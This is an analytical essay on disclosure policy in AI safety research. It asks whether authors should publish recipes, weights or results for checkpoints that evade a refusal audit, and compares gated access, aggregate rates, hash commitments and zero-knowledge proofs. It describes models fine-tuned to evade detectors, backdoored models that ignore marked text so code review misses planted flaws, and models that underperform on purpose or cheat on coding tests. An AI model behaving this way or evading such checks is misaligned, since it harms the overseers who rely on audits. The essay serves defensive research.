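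Hurtado's audit seems closer to the second detector. It has no classifier that someone could retrain on checkpoints that evade it, and moving its threshold to catch more of them would also flag more clean ones. But the example assumes that twenty repositories depend on the detector, while Hurtado assumes that no company's users depend on his audit. Instructions for evading a test that no one runs give attackers little for now, though that could change if a platform adopted the audit after publication.

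### Why software rules may not carry over

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because they thought AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking that those conclusions applied to AI. They argue that publishing software flaws usually helps defenders, but for reasons specific to software. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws on their own.

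Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He said there was no simple, fully effective fix short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The flaw was real and building owners had an interest in knowing about it, but they could do little about it cheaply. The second detector in the table is in a similar position.

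Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the lock case than the software case, because it exploits ordinary social habits. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they relied on people recognising each other by voice, a habit no update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

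This argument only partly fits checkpoint audits. An audit is software that runs on files, and Shevlane and Dafoe consider digital systems the easiest to repair at scale. If a better audit existed, a repository could install it without changing anybody's habits. But Shevlane and Dafoe's warning against assuming that a repair is available still applies. Their paper is a framework with illustrations and contains no count of attacks that publication caused or prevented, so readers can use it to organise a decision but not to estimate the probabilities.

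### Two releases from 2019 and before

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a debate that began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that produced unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments, so it withheld the weights of the larger versions and adopted a "staged release", which it described as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Two critics, both master's students at Brown University, built and published a replica to show that a malicious actor could do the same and that partial publication was futile. One of them also drew on computer security, pointing out that software embargoes often last about a month, while OpenAI's had lasted several.

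Grover's developers published its code but at first gave the larger weights only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later. OpenAI also delayed the full GPT-2, releasing it in November 2019. Anyone can now download far more capable models, so withholding the weights was at most a temporary obstacle. We can't tell whether the delay prevented any misuse, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. OpenAI had no patch to wait for, but the delay gave other people time to study the risks and prepare. That is also about the most a delay could achieve when a detector can be evaded and has no known repair.

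Endgame, a security company, faced a decision closer to Hurtado's. Its researchers had released the "malware gym", a training environment in which a program learns by trial and error to alter malicious files so that a machine-learning malware detector fails to flag them. They had also released EMBER, a dataset with a working detector that others could attack. In the week after OpenAI's announcement, they explained their reasons in a post. Elastic, which joined forces with Endgame in October 2019, now publishes it as *Why we release our security research*.

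The researchers justify releasing the gym by arguing that the detector it targeted resembled commercial products without copying any of them, that using the method in a real attack would have taken considerable effort, and that attackers had easier ways to get past security software. They also point out that they published the best defence they knew of. They recommend that anyone planning such a release consult people who have no stake in it, notify affected parties early and expect public criticism.

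Hurtado also argues that his attack adds little to what attackers can do, but Endgame could support the claim by comparing its attack with easier alternatives, and it published a defence with the attack. However, Endgame was justifying its own conduct, and its account contains no evidence about who later used the gym. The researchers did not favour openness in every case. They thought OpenAI had set a useful precedent, and they proposed that anyone who builds a possibly dangerous model submit it for review. If the reviewers agreed that it was dangerous, a published report would describe the model and include a mitigation strategy.

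### Credit for attacks

Authors also have a professional reason to publish attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field rewards people more for breaking systems than for protecting them. Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 overview papers on AI security and privacy and counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for each defence. In a further set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15. Among the cited papers from security venues, attacks outnumbered defences by 2.1 to 1, while those from AI venues included about as many attacks as defences.

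These ratios depend on which overviews he included. Before he removed duplicates, one overview of black-box attacks supplied 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on certified robustness, a type of provable defence, supplied 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. His method also handles papers like Hurtado's awkwardly, because he classified a paper with both an attack and a defence by whichever was dominant and left it out of the count if neither was.

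His explanation of the imbalance is more persuasive than the count. An attack succeeds if it breaks one system once, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt. Demonstrating an attack also takes less work than building a defence, and companies often keep their own defences private.

Zhang considers two objections. The first is that researchers in a young field have to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, so an excess of attack papers may be healthy. He accepts this for some subfields but notes that the excess grew between 2017 and 2022, when the field was maturing. The second is that good defences already exist and the difficulty is getting organisations to use them. He agrees that this is part of the problem but replies that defences hidden inside companies don't add to shared knowledge. He doesn't want fewer attack papers,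 and he leaves open what would improve the incentives.

For a detection paper, these incentives favor both hiding a failure and publishing it in full. An author who reports that the detector fails against an informed attacker may look less successful to reviewers than one who never tested it that way, which is a reason to leave the result out. But a completed attack also counts as a second contribution, and complete instructions make that contribution look more substantial. Reviewers could reduce both pressures by giving credit for an honest test and accepting proof of it other than published instructions.

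### How much to say

Zhong and Raghunathan, whose *Watch the Weights* helped establish the kind of measurement Hurtado uses, disclose their method's weakness briefly. In their limitations section, they write that the method is not robust to adversaries, name one possible way around it and suggest how a defender might notice, but they report no experiment on either point. They also call the method dual-use in their impact statement, because people could use it to bypass a model's safeguards, as one of their own experiments did. Their code is public.

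A platform that reads this statement learns not to depend on the method against informed attackers but still doesn't know whether the evasion works in practice, how much effort it takes or how often the suggested countermeasure would catch it. An expert attacker gets an idea but would still have to develop and test it. The statement is honest and takes little work to write, but it falls short of the standard that Carlini and colleagues set, which requires testing the evasion.

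An author who does try the attack can publish the measurements without the procedure. The most useful figures would be how many models the attack worked on, how often it succeeded, how much computing it took, and whether the altered model was still unsafe and still coherent. These figures matter to a platform's plans because an evasion that takes an expert a week per model calls for a different response from one that anybody can repeat in minutes. Hurtado's evidence comes from a single small model, so a platform can conclude that evasion is possible, but not how reliably the attack would work on the larger models that people mostly worry about.

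Publishing the recipe for an attack lets other researchers repeat it, check whether a stronger one exists and test new detectors against it, but it also lets attackers use the recipe. Shevlane and Dafoe think that the people who gain most from a publication are those skilled enough to apply it but not to have discovered it. Who these people are depends on what the author releases. An insight alone mostly helps attackers who are nearly as skilled as the researcher. Code helps less skilled attackers, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. Publishing a recipe rather than a sentence describing the weakness therefore helps more attackers, while a platform that only needs a warning can get one from the sentence, and a better one from measurements of the failure.

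The arguments for openness nearly always support testing a detector against an informed attacker and publishing the result. They support printing the evasion recipe mainly when defenders can use it to repair the detector, or when the evasion is so easy to rediscover that withholding it would protect no one. Hurtado's audit has no obvious repair, and he says that ordinary fine-tuning does not cause the same failure, which makes accidental rediscovery less likely. His warning was clearly worth publishing, but his reasons for printing the full recipe are weaker and depend heavily on no one yet relying on the audit, as far as he knew.

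## Does withholding the evaded weights help when the recipe is public?

Hurtado published the recipe for evading his audit but withheld the checkpoint he made with it. Anyone who can follow the recipe can make a similar checkpoint, so withholding his copy affects only people who would use a finished one but can't or won't make their own. There are probably very few such people in his case, but there could be many more if the model were larger, the training more expensive or the recipe secret.

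### What the weights add to the recipe

Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint can use it the same day. They don't need training hardware, and they don't need to know how to train a model or tell when a training run has gone wrong. Even a complete recipe saves them much less work, because they still have to find a suitable machine, write any unpublished code, and check that the result is both unsafe and undetected.

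The recipe is more useful in other ways. A checkpoint is one altered copy of one model, and it evades one version of one detector. If the maintainer changes the detector, the checkpoint may stop working, and someone who only downloaded it won't know how to make another. Someone with the recipe can try again, or try it on a newer and larger model. A skilled attacker would therefore usually prefer the recipe, while an unskilled one can only use the weights.

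Released weights are also easier for a platform to recognise. It can keep a hash of the published file and reject exact copies. A small edit would change the hash, but the platform could then compare the weights themselves, which would still be almost identical to the published ones. When people make their own checkpoints from a recipe, the platform has no published file to compare them with.

### Who would gain from a finished checkpoint

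When the recipe is already public, releasing the weights adds harm only through people who would use them but could not or would not reproduce them. Most people who want an uncensored model could do the same harm with an ordinary one, so the release adds no harm in their case.

Ordinary uncensored models are plentiful. 10a Labs counted thousands of them, and one online catalogue now lists more than 15,000 abliterated models from over 3,600 authors, though it seems to include repackaged copies. Sokhansanj found in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that more than half of the models identified in that study came in a file format suited to consumer hardware. An average person can simply download a model that doesn't refuse, as the forum post *what does abliteration actually cost* points out. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), criminals increasingly use uncensored models to run malicious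 services.

These people run the model on a computer or server they control, where it doesn't have to pass an audit, so a checkpoint that can pass one is no more useful to them than one that can't. Hurtado's checkpoint would probably be less useful than most, because it has only 1.5 billion parameters and solved 51% of a standard set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 57% for the original model. Someone looking for help with a crime could download a much more capable uncensored model.

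A checkpoint that evades an audit is useful to someone who has to pass that audit, such as an uploader who wants a repository to list an unsafe model as clean. As far as anyone knows, no repository was running Hurtado's audit when he published, so probably almost no one needed such a checkpoint.

Suppose that repositories adopted the audit and that 40 people wanted an unsafe checkpoint that could pass it. Hurtado ran all his experiments on one Apple computer with 64 GB of memory, so few of the 40 would lack the hardware, though they would need some experience of training models. Suppose 25 of them could and would follow the recipe. Withholding Hurtado's copy would then stop at most the other 15, and only while none of the 25 shared a copy. If each of the 25 had an independent 10% chance of sharing, the chance that nobody shared would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. On average, withholding would keep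 the checkpoint from 15 × 0.07, or about one person.

More generally, if *n* people want the checkpoint, *r* of them reproduce it, and each of those shares it with probability *q*, then withholding keeps it from (*n* − *r*) × (1 − *q*)ʳ people on average. This number falls quickly as *r* rises, because fewer people depend on the author's copy and more people could share their own. The table keeps the 40 people and the 10% chance of sharing, and changes one feature of the case at a time. All the numbers are invented.

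| Case | Can and will reproduce it | Need a finished copy | Chance that nobody shares | Kept out on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, cheap training, public recipe | 25 | 15 | 7% | 1 |
| Much larger model | 8 | 32 | 43% | 14 |
| Costly training | 2 | 38 | 81% | 31 |
| No printed recipe | 3 | 37 | 73% | 27 |

The calculation treats everyone who gets the checkpoint as equally dangerous and ignores how long a copy takes to spread. The chance of sharing may also be well above 10%, since people who make uncensored models often upload and repackage them. A higher chance would make withholding less effective in every row, but the effect would be smallest where hardly anyone can reproduce the checkpoint.

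### Larger models, costlier training and secret recipes

A larger model takes far more hardware to alter than to run. By a common rule of thumb, training every weight of a model in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 24 GB, which fits on Hurtado's computer. The larger of the two open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion parameters and would need about 1,870 GB. That is the memory of about two dozen high-end graphics processors with 80 GB each, but one is enough to run the model, which OpenAI distributes in compressed form.

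A model's size alone would stop many individuals from following the recipe, but it won't stop a determined group, because people can rent machines large enough for the training and some methods train only a small part of a model, which needs much less memory. A larger model is also more capable, so each person who obtained an unsafe copy could do more harm with it. Both effects make withholding the weights more worthwhile for larger models.

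Training can also be expensive because it needs special data or a long process of trial and error. A written recipe that describes all of this may still be of little use to someone without the money or the data. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing and provides the result of that training.

An author who keeps the recipe secret has a strong reason to withhold the weights too. The weights may be the only way most people could get the model the paper describes. Publishing them would also make the recipe easier to work out, because anyone could compare them with the original model and see what had changed. Skilled people may still work out a withheld recipe on their own, as outsiders reportedly did with quantum circuits that Google had withheld.

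### What OpenAI did with its misused models

OpenAI faced the case of expensive training in 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models. It wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make them. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the larger model that almost never refused harmful requests, and trained them further to be as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking.

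OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, a strong training system and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system and some data that only OpenAI had. They also note that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. A novice who obtained one of the resulting checkpoints would not have had to pay for the training, collect the data or do the expert work.

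OpenAI did not release the misused versions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, and OpenAI also took comments from outside safety experts. Wallace and colleagues published their procedure only in outline. They acknowledge that even an outline gives attackers some information, but they judge that openness about the process matters more. OpenAI shared less of the recipe than Hurtado did, and both withheld the weights. Neither Hurtado nor Wallace and colleagues give a separate reason for withholding them.

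Wallace and colleagues used marginal reasoning to help decide whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss itself. Because OpenAI can't do much about an open-weight model after release, they put extra emphasis on "differential harm", the change in malicious capability compared with existing technology. The versions they had trained for misuse were weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. In biology, those versions matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight competitors. The competitors hadn't been given the same training, so the real gap was probably smaller.

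By that comparison alone, releasing the misused versions might also have provided little marginal uplift, at least in biology. But OpenAI had much less reason to release them, because many people could use gpt-oss for ordinary work, while a version trained for harm would help a small number of researchers.

Withholding is also easier to reverse. An author can release a private checkpoint later if it turns out to be harmless, but can't take back a published one if a large repository later adopts the audit. This is probably the best reason for Hurtado's decision. His checkpoint would have been of little use to attackers when he published his work, but he couldn't know who would later rely on the audit.

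### What defenders lose

Researchers building a new detector would like to test it on a checkpoint that evaded the last one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, depended on unsafe models that others had released. To find behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, such as a backdoor, they train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something it doesn't do on ordinary prompts.

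Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on four backdoored models they had built and four that others had published. They also tested a published model that deliberately underperforms and one that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The method gave a signal on all of them, but the results were clearest on the team's own models. The team warns that home-made examples may be easier to catch than behaviour that emerges naturally or that an adversary has worked to hide, and says that stronger evidence from other people's models would be valuable. Yet they withheld their own harmful checkpoints, so the next team will also be short of other people's models to test.

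Even a partial restriction can weaken research. Hurtado wanted a second guard model to check the labels from his first, but the publicly known guards that detect refusals, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, were available only to approved users. He instead used one that detects harmful answers. When the two guards disagreed about a checkpoint, the comparison was less informative than he wanted because they measured different things.

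One reply is that defenders can make their own test cases. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, withheld their backdoored models and pointed readers to published attack methods and the training details in their appendix. This works well if a model is easy to remake, but then withholding the original does little to stop attackers. If it is hard to remake, withholding it hinders both attackers and defenders more.

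People who build detectors generally know how to train a model, but many people who would misuse an unsafe one do not. Publishing the recipe but withholding the weights therefore slows the first group somewhat and may stop the second altogether. It does nothing to stop skilled attackers. It also makes results harder to compare, because two teams that follow the same recipe will get somewhat different checkpoints, and one team's detector may look better only because its checkpoint was easier to detect.

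The lost test case is also mainly useful as a quick first check, because it was altered to evade an old detector. A new detector that misses it has an obvious problem, but one that catches it may still fail against someone who has studied the new detector. Carlini and colleagues require testing against that kind of attacker, so a developer has to attempt a fresh attack anyway.

An author can offer that check without releasing the checkpoint. Other researchers could send their detectors, and the author could run them on the checkpoint and send back the scores. This takes the author's time, and the researchers have to trust the scores, but it may be enough for one small model.

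### Four release policies from 2026

Four papers from 2026 took different approaches to releasing models with hidden behaviour. One is by Haselhorst and colleagues, and another is by Mahmoud and colleagues. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) studied models that ignore any text marked in a certain way, so that a model reviewing code could miss a planted flaw. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that harmlessly switch languages when given a trigger phrase.

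| Paper | What the altered models do | What the authors release | What they withhold or restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Give harmful advice, refuse harmless requests or misbehave in other ways after a trigger | Code for finding and evaluating the internal features that backdoors share | Backdoored models and the data used to create them |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Among other things, produce sexist text or make romantic advances to distressed users | Code and whatever else is needed to reproduce the detection method | Harmful checkpoints and the training data containing the triggers |
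| Russinovich | Ignore marked text | Training and detection methods, detectors and tools that generate training data | Backdoored checkpoints, available for research only, with approval of each request |
| Antoun and colleagues | Continue an English text in French or German | Interpretability models for studying the trigger | Users must accept a licence that forbids building harmful hidden behaviours |

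Mahmoud and colleagues take a position close to Hurtado's. They withhold the finished models to reduce misuse, and they say that readers can replicate the work. Their models range from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Remaking the largest takes far more hardware than remaking the smallest, so withholding the largest probably prevents more misuse than withholding the smallest.

Haselhorst and colleagues also withhold the data, which makes an exact copy harder to produce. But few attackers would probably want a model whose main peculiarity is that it answers racist prompts with sexist remarks. Giving other researchers this model as a test case may be worth more than the protection gained by withholding it. The model that makes romantic advances to distressed users is a stronger candidate for withholding, since someone could deploy it against vulnerable people.

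Russinovich separates the recipe from the weights most explicitly. He published the recipe because the attack takes little more than one idea and access to a fine-tuning service, while auditing for it depends on details that are easier to miss. He restricted the checkpoints because they are "directly usable artifacts". Microsoft, where he works, approved the release through its responsible-AI review. The other three ethics statements don't mention such a review.

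His checkpoints range from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, and the restriction probably matters much more for the largest. With the method and data tools public, a competent person could remake the small ones fairly cheaply, so he could have released those openly and restricted only the others. Anyone who knows the marking convention can expose one of these models with a few test questions, so publishing it gives potential victims some protection if they think to check.

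Antoun and colleagues avoided most of the problem by studying a harmless behaviour. An attacker gains nothing from a model that switches to French, but researchers can still study how a trigger works inside it and measure automatically whether the switch happened. They released sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that break a language model's activations into simpler features, under a licence that covers even the insights users derive from them. That term would be very hard to enforce, because nobody can tell which insights went into somebody else's model. Choosing a harmless behaviour limits the risk even if people ignore the licence.

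The disadvantage is that a harmless model may be a poor stand-in for a dangerous one. Antoun and colleagues found that the features that reveal a trigger are often not the ones that control the behaviour, and they expect this to hold for dangerous models too. They are less confident that the same layers and features will be involved, and they say that backdoors involving harmful instructions may work through other parts of a model.

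A checkpoint audit could have a harmless test case of the same kind. A researcher could train a small model to refuse questions about gardening, remove that refusal, and see whether an audit built to look for gardening refusals detects the change. If the altered model evaded the audit, the researcher could publish it safely, because the removed refusal covered only gardening. The test would be informative only if refusals about gardening work internally like refusals about weapons. The researcher would first have to check that on a private set of harmful checkpoints, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

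### What gated access requires

When no harmless substitute will do, gated access lets some defenders use the real checkpoint. A reviewer has to check who the applicants are. An address at a university or company shows where a person works, but the reviewer also needs a project description specific enough to judge, and should confirm it through a contact the applicant didn't supply. Independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them, so a fair process would accept other evidence, such as published work or a reference from someone the reviewer knows.

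Approved applicants then agree to terms. For an unsafe checkpoint, these should at least limit its use to the stated project, forbid passing it on, specify where it may be stored and require deletion at the end. They should also cover models derived from it, since a slightly altered copy would be just as dangerous. Terms mostly influence people with a job or reputation to lose, and they can't retrieve a leaked copy.

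Someone must also have the authority to refuse requests, and must apply the same criteria to everyone. Authors are badly placed to do this alone, because the applicants who most want a checkpoint may be rivals hoping to show that the detector is worse than claimed. An author may also change jobs or stop answering email. Russinovich's statement says each request needs approval, but doesn't identify who decides or on what grounds. A large company can assign the task to a permanent team, but a researcher at a small one would probably need a university, a safety institute or the repository to do it.

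Each person approved to receive a checkpoint might leak it. If 30 people receive it and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. An approval process should therefore admit few people and mainly protect checkpoints that are hard to remake. OpenAI's misused versions of gpt-oss would justify that effort if outside researchers needed them. Hurtado's checkpoint probably would not, since most of the researchers he would approve could make their own from his recipe.

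## What can readers verify when only aggregate rates are reported?

Readers who can't obtain an unsafe checkpoint have to rely on the figures in the paper. Hurtado withheld the answers that his evasive checkpoint gave to harmful prompts and published rates instead. In the most important result, a guard model classified the checkpoint's answers to all 20 prompts that he hadn't used in training as unsafe. This is good evidence that the checkpoint usually complied with harmful requests, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have done harm with its answers.

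### What 20 out of 20 establishes

A model can score 20 out of 20 without being unsafe every time. If it gave unsafe answers to 90% of all such prompts, it would still have a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20 of them (0.9²⁰). At 80%, the chance would be about 1%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a perfect score, the lower end is the rate *p* at which that score would have a 2.5% chance of occurring:

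*p*²⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83

The 2.5% is half of the remaining 5%, because the standard method splits that 5% equally between errors in each direction. Hurtado reports the same interval, from 0.83 to 1. A perfect score on 100 prompts would have raised the lower end to 0.96, and a perfect score on 300 would have raised it to 0.99.

The interval applies only to the checkpoint Hurtado tested. A second run of the same training recipe, or a run on a larger model, might turn out differently, however many prompts he tried on the first. He saved five checkpoints during training and reports one, which had to be judged unsafe to qualify. If he used the same 20 prompts to choose that checkpoint and to measure it, the interval is somewhat too favourable.

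The calculation also treats the 20 prompts as a random draw from a larger population. Nobody has a complete list of harmful requests, so the population is effectively whatever benchmarks a researcher uses. The 500 harmful requests that Hurtado used to build the audit cover seven kinds of misuse, including fraud, hacking, and chemical and biological harm. If the 20 held-out prompts were spread evenly over the same seven kinds, there would be about three of each. Even a perfect three out of three supports a lower bound of only 29%, so readers can conclude little about any one kind of request.

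### What a rate can hide

A model that gives unsafe answers to 16 of 20 prompts, or 80%, might comply with all 16 requests about fraud and insults and refuse all four about biological weapons. Another model with the same rate might comply with 13 of the requests about fraud and insults and three of those about biological weapons. Most people would be more worried about the second model, but readers can't distinguish the two from the overall rate alone.

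A rate also counts an answer as unsafe whether it is a workable plan or a few vague sentences. Hurtado stopped every answer at 256 tokens, roughly 190 English words, which is enough to show that a model complies but often too short for complete instructions. He says his labels show whether a model refuses, not whether it is harmless. His evidence that the checkpoint still worked came from general tests of language, knowledge and maths, and a model could do reasonably well on those while giving useless advice about explosives.

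Another of his figures is hard to interpret without the text of the answers. A keyword search found refusal phrases in 15% of them. If the search covered the same 20 prompts, three answers contained a refusal phrase even though the guard labelled all 20 unsafe. The model may have apologised and then complied, used the phrase in another sense, or actually refused, in which case the guard's label was wrong. If all three were real refusals, the correct count of unsafe answers would be 17 out of 20, with an interval from 62% to 97%.

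### How far to trust the judge

Random mistakes by the guard would not weaken the 20-out-of-20 result much. Suppose the guard caught every unsafe answer but also flagged a share *f* of the safe ones. If the true rate were *p*, the reported rate would be *p* + *f*(1 − *p*). The lower bound on *p* would fall from 83% to 81% with *f* at 10%, and to 66% with *f* at 50%. Random mistakes matter more when the reported rate is low, since with *f* at 10%, a model that gave only safe answers would have a reported unsafe rate of 10%. For a high rate, the main danger is a systematic mistake, such as flagging every reply that complies with a harmful prompt as unsafe.

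Hurtado's second guard, which agreed with the first on 55 of 59 checkpoints (93%), offers a partial check on this. But most of these checkpoints were uncensored, so two careless judges could also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Hurtado reports 0.78 without a full breakdown, but his figures imply that the first guard labelled 49 checkpoints as uncensored and the second labelled 47. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "uncensored" for about 66.2% of checkpoints and on "clean" for about 3.4%, or 69.6% overall. They actually agreed on 93.2%, so kappa is (0.932 − 0.696) / (1 − 0.696), or about 0.78. A second guard that called every checkpoint uncensored would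 have matched the first 83% of the time but had a kappa of 0.

With agreement this far above chance, the labels probably don't depend on one guard's quirks, but both guards could make the same mistakes. The comparison also covers labels for whole checkpoints, and Hurtado reports no second set of labels for the 20 answers from the checkpoint he trained to evade the audit. He leaves checking by human readers to future work.

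### Disclosures short of the raw answers

Authors can publish more than a bare rate without publishing the answers.

| Disclosure | What readers gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rates by category | They can see whether the model complied with the most dangerous requests or mostly with mild ones | Attackers learn which requests work best, and small categories give very uncertain rates |
| The judge's prompts and settings | They can test the judge on other answers and find its mistakes | A developer can train a model to satisfy that particular judge |
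| Redacted examples | They can see whether answers are specific and relevant | An expert may fill in the gaps, or the author may pick unrepresentative examples |
| Independent replication under confidentiality | Someone without a stake in the result reads the answers or repeats the test | Another copy exists that could leak, and readers must trust the replicator |
| Hash commitment | They can later check that the author has not changed the results | It reveals almost nothing now, and the author may never open it |

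Judge prompts and rates by category are probably worth publishing in nearly every case. They add little for attackers, who can already find the benchmark questions and try them. Hurtado offers his keyword list and judge prompts on request, and his main guard model is public, so another researcher who had the answers could check his labels fairly precisely.

Redacted examples can prove very little, because the details that make an answer dangerous are often the ones that show it is substantive. An author can at least avoid picking convenient examples by deciding in advance which answers to publish, such as the third and thirteenth, whatever they contain.

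This problem is more serious in biology, because a convincing example of a harmful answer might itself help someone cause harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the task sets also had results for experts who had only the internet, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

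Zhang and colleagues report these results as scores for groups of people on named benchmarks. These scores are more informative than the headline ratio, which would be the same whether scores rose from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. Many of the questions also have fixed correct answers, so the scores depend less on a judge's opinion than Hurtado's do. But some of the benchmarks are proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect those questions or give them to other novices. Readers have to accept that the questions measure something relevant to making a pathogen, and a correct answer doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work.

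Keeping questions private also protected the measurement. A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. Publishing the harmful prompts from an audit could cause a similar problem, because a developer could train a model to refuse only those prompts.

### How a hash commitment works

An author who is not ready to show the results can still fix them in place. A hash, the short fingerprint that publishers use when they sign models, also works as a sealed envelope:

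1. The author puts the prompts, answers and judge's labels into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. The author computes the file's hash and prints it in the paper.
3. Readers can't work backwards from the hash to the file. The random number also stops them from guessing likely contents and checking whether the hashes match.
4. Later, the author gives the file to a reviewer or publishes it.
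5. The recipient computes the hash again. If it matches the printed one, the file is the same as it was at publication.

Publishing a hash of the answers prevents an author from quietly replacing weak answers with better ones after someone questions the result. It doesn't show that the original answers were genuine, since the author can commit to invented answers just as easily. An author could also commit to several files and reveal only the most favorable one, so a paper should print one hash and describe what the file contains.

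The AI company Anthropic uses commitments for software flaws that its Claude models find. When it described some flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, it also published hashes for many others and promised to reveal the details once fixes were in place. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a document that includes the affected project, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. The ledger shows only the hash and a date until the maintainers are told of the flaw. It adds the severity ratings after Anthropic has sent the report, and the project's name and the kind of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then download the document and check it against the hash.

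Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries and duplicates in the ledger, so readers can see how many commitments it abandoned. The dates are less reliable because Anthropic takes them from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. A hash printed in a paper has a publication date that the author doesn't control.

A detection paper would need a different rule for opening the commitment. Anthropic can reveal a flaw when its disclosure period ends, but a harmful answer doesn't become harmless after any particular delay. The author could instead name a person or institution entitled to inspect the file if someone disputes the results.

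### Google's hidden circuits

With a commitment, readers must wait for the evidence, whereas a zero-knowledge proof lets someone show now that a statement is true while keeping the evidence secret. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing team used such a proof to support a claim about breaking the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum.

These currencies use elliptic-curve cryptography, which is secure against ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could break it using Shor's algorithm, but no such machine exists yet. Researchers estimate how large the machine would have to be. They design a circuit, which is a sequence of operations for a quantum computer, and count its qubits (units of memory) and Toffoli gates (operations that largely determine how long the circuit takes to run).

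Craig Gidney, a researcher on the team, had found a way to carry out this attack with about a tenth of the resources. Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he meant to publish the method, as he had published similar ones, but others objected that it might help attackers more than defenders, since hardware companies in particular might not replace their cryptography in time. The team agreed to publish the resources the attack requires and keep the circuits secret.

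In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two circuits for the whole attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit in minutes. The previous estimate was nearly 20 times as many physical qubits.

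They gave two reasons for publishing the figures. If currency developers overestimated the cost of an attack, they might wait too long before switching to cryptography that resists quantum computers. An unsupported claim would also be harmful, because rumours of an attack can damage confidence in a currency even if the attack is impossible. As for the circuits, they pointed out that coordinated disclosure allows longer embargoes for flaws that are hard to fix, and they considered this flaw one of them. Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), says the company had also "engaged with the U.S. government". It doesn't name the agencies or describe their advice, so outsiders can't tell how much the consultation influenced the decision. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to follow the same approach.

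### What the proof showed

Google produced its proof with SP1, software that can prove a program ran correctly on a secret input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. If the total is 5, a reader can verify that the program produced 5, but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

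In Google's case, the secret input was the circuit, and the program checked it as follows:

1. It computed the circuit's hash and published it, which committed Google to that circuit.
2. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input and compared each result with the correct answer.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and checked that they were within the stated limits.

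SP1 then produced a short proof that the program had finished without an error, and anybody could verify that proof on an ordinary computer.

Generating the tests from the circuit kept Google from choosing easy ones. A dishonest author could still make trivial changes to a bad circuit, generating new tests each time, until one version passed. Babbush and colleagues therefore needed enough tests to make this hopeless. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all the tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The calculation is the same as for Hurtado's 20 prompts, but the standard is far stricter. At Hurtado's 2.5%, an author who could retry in secret would succeed by luck about once in 40 attempts.

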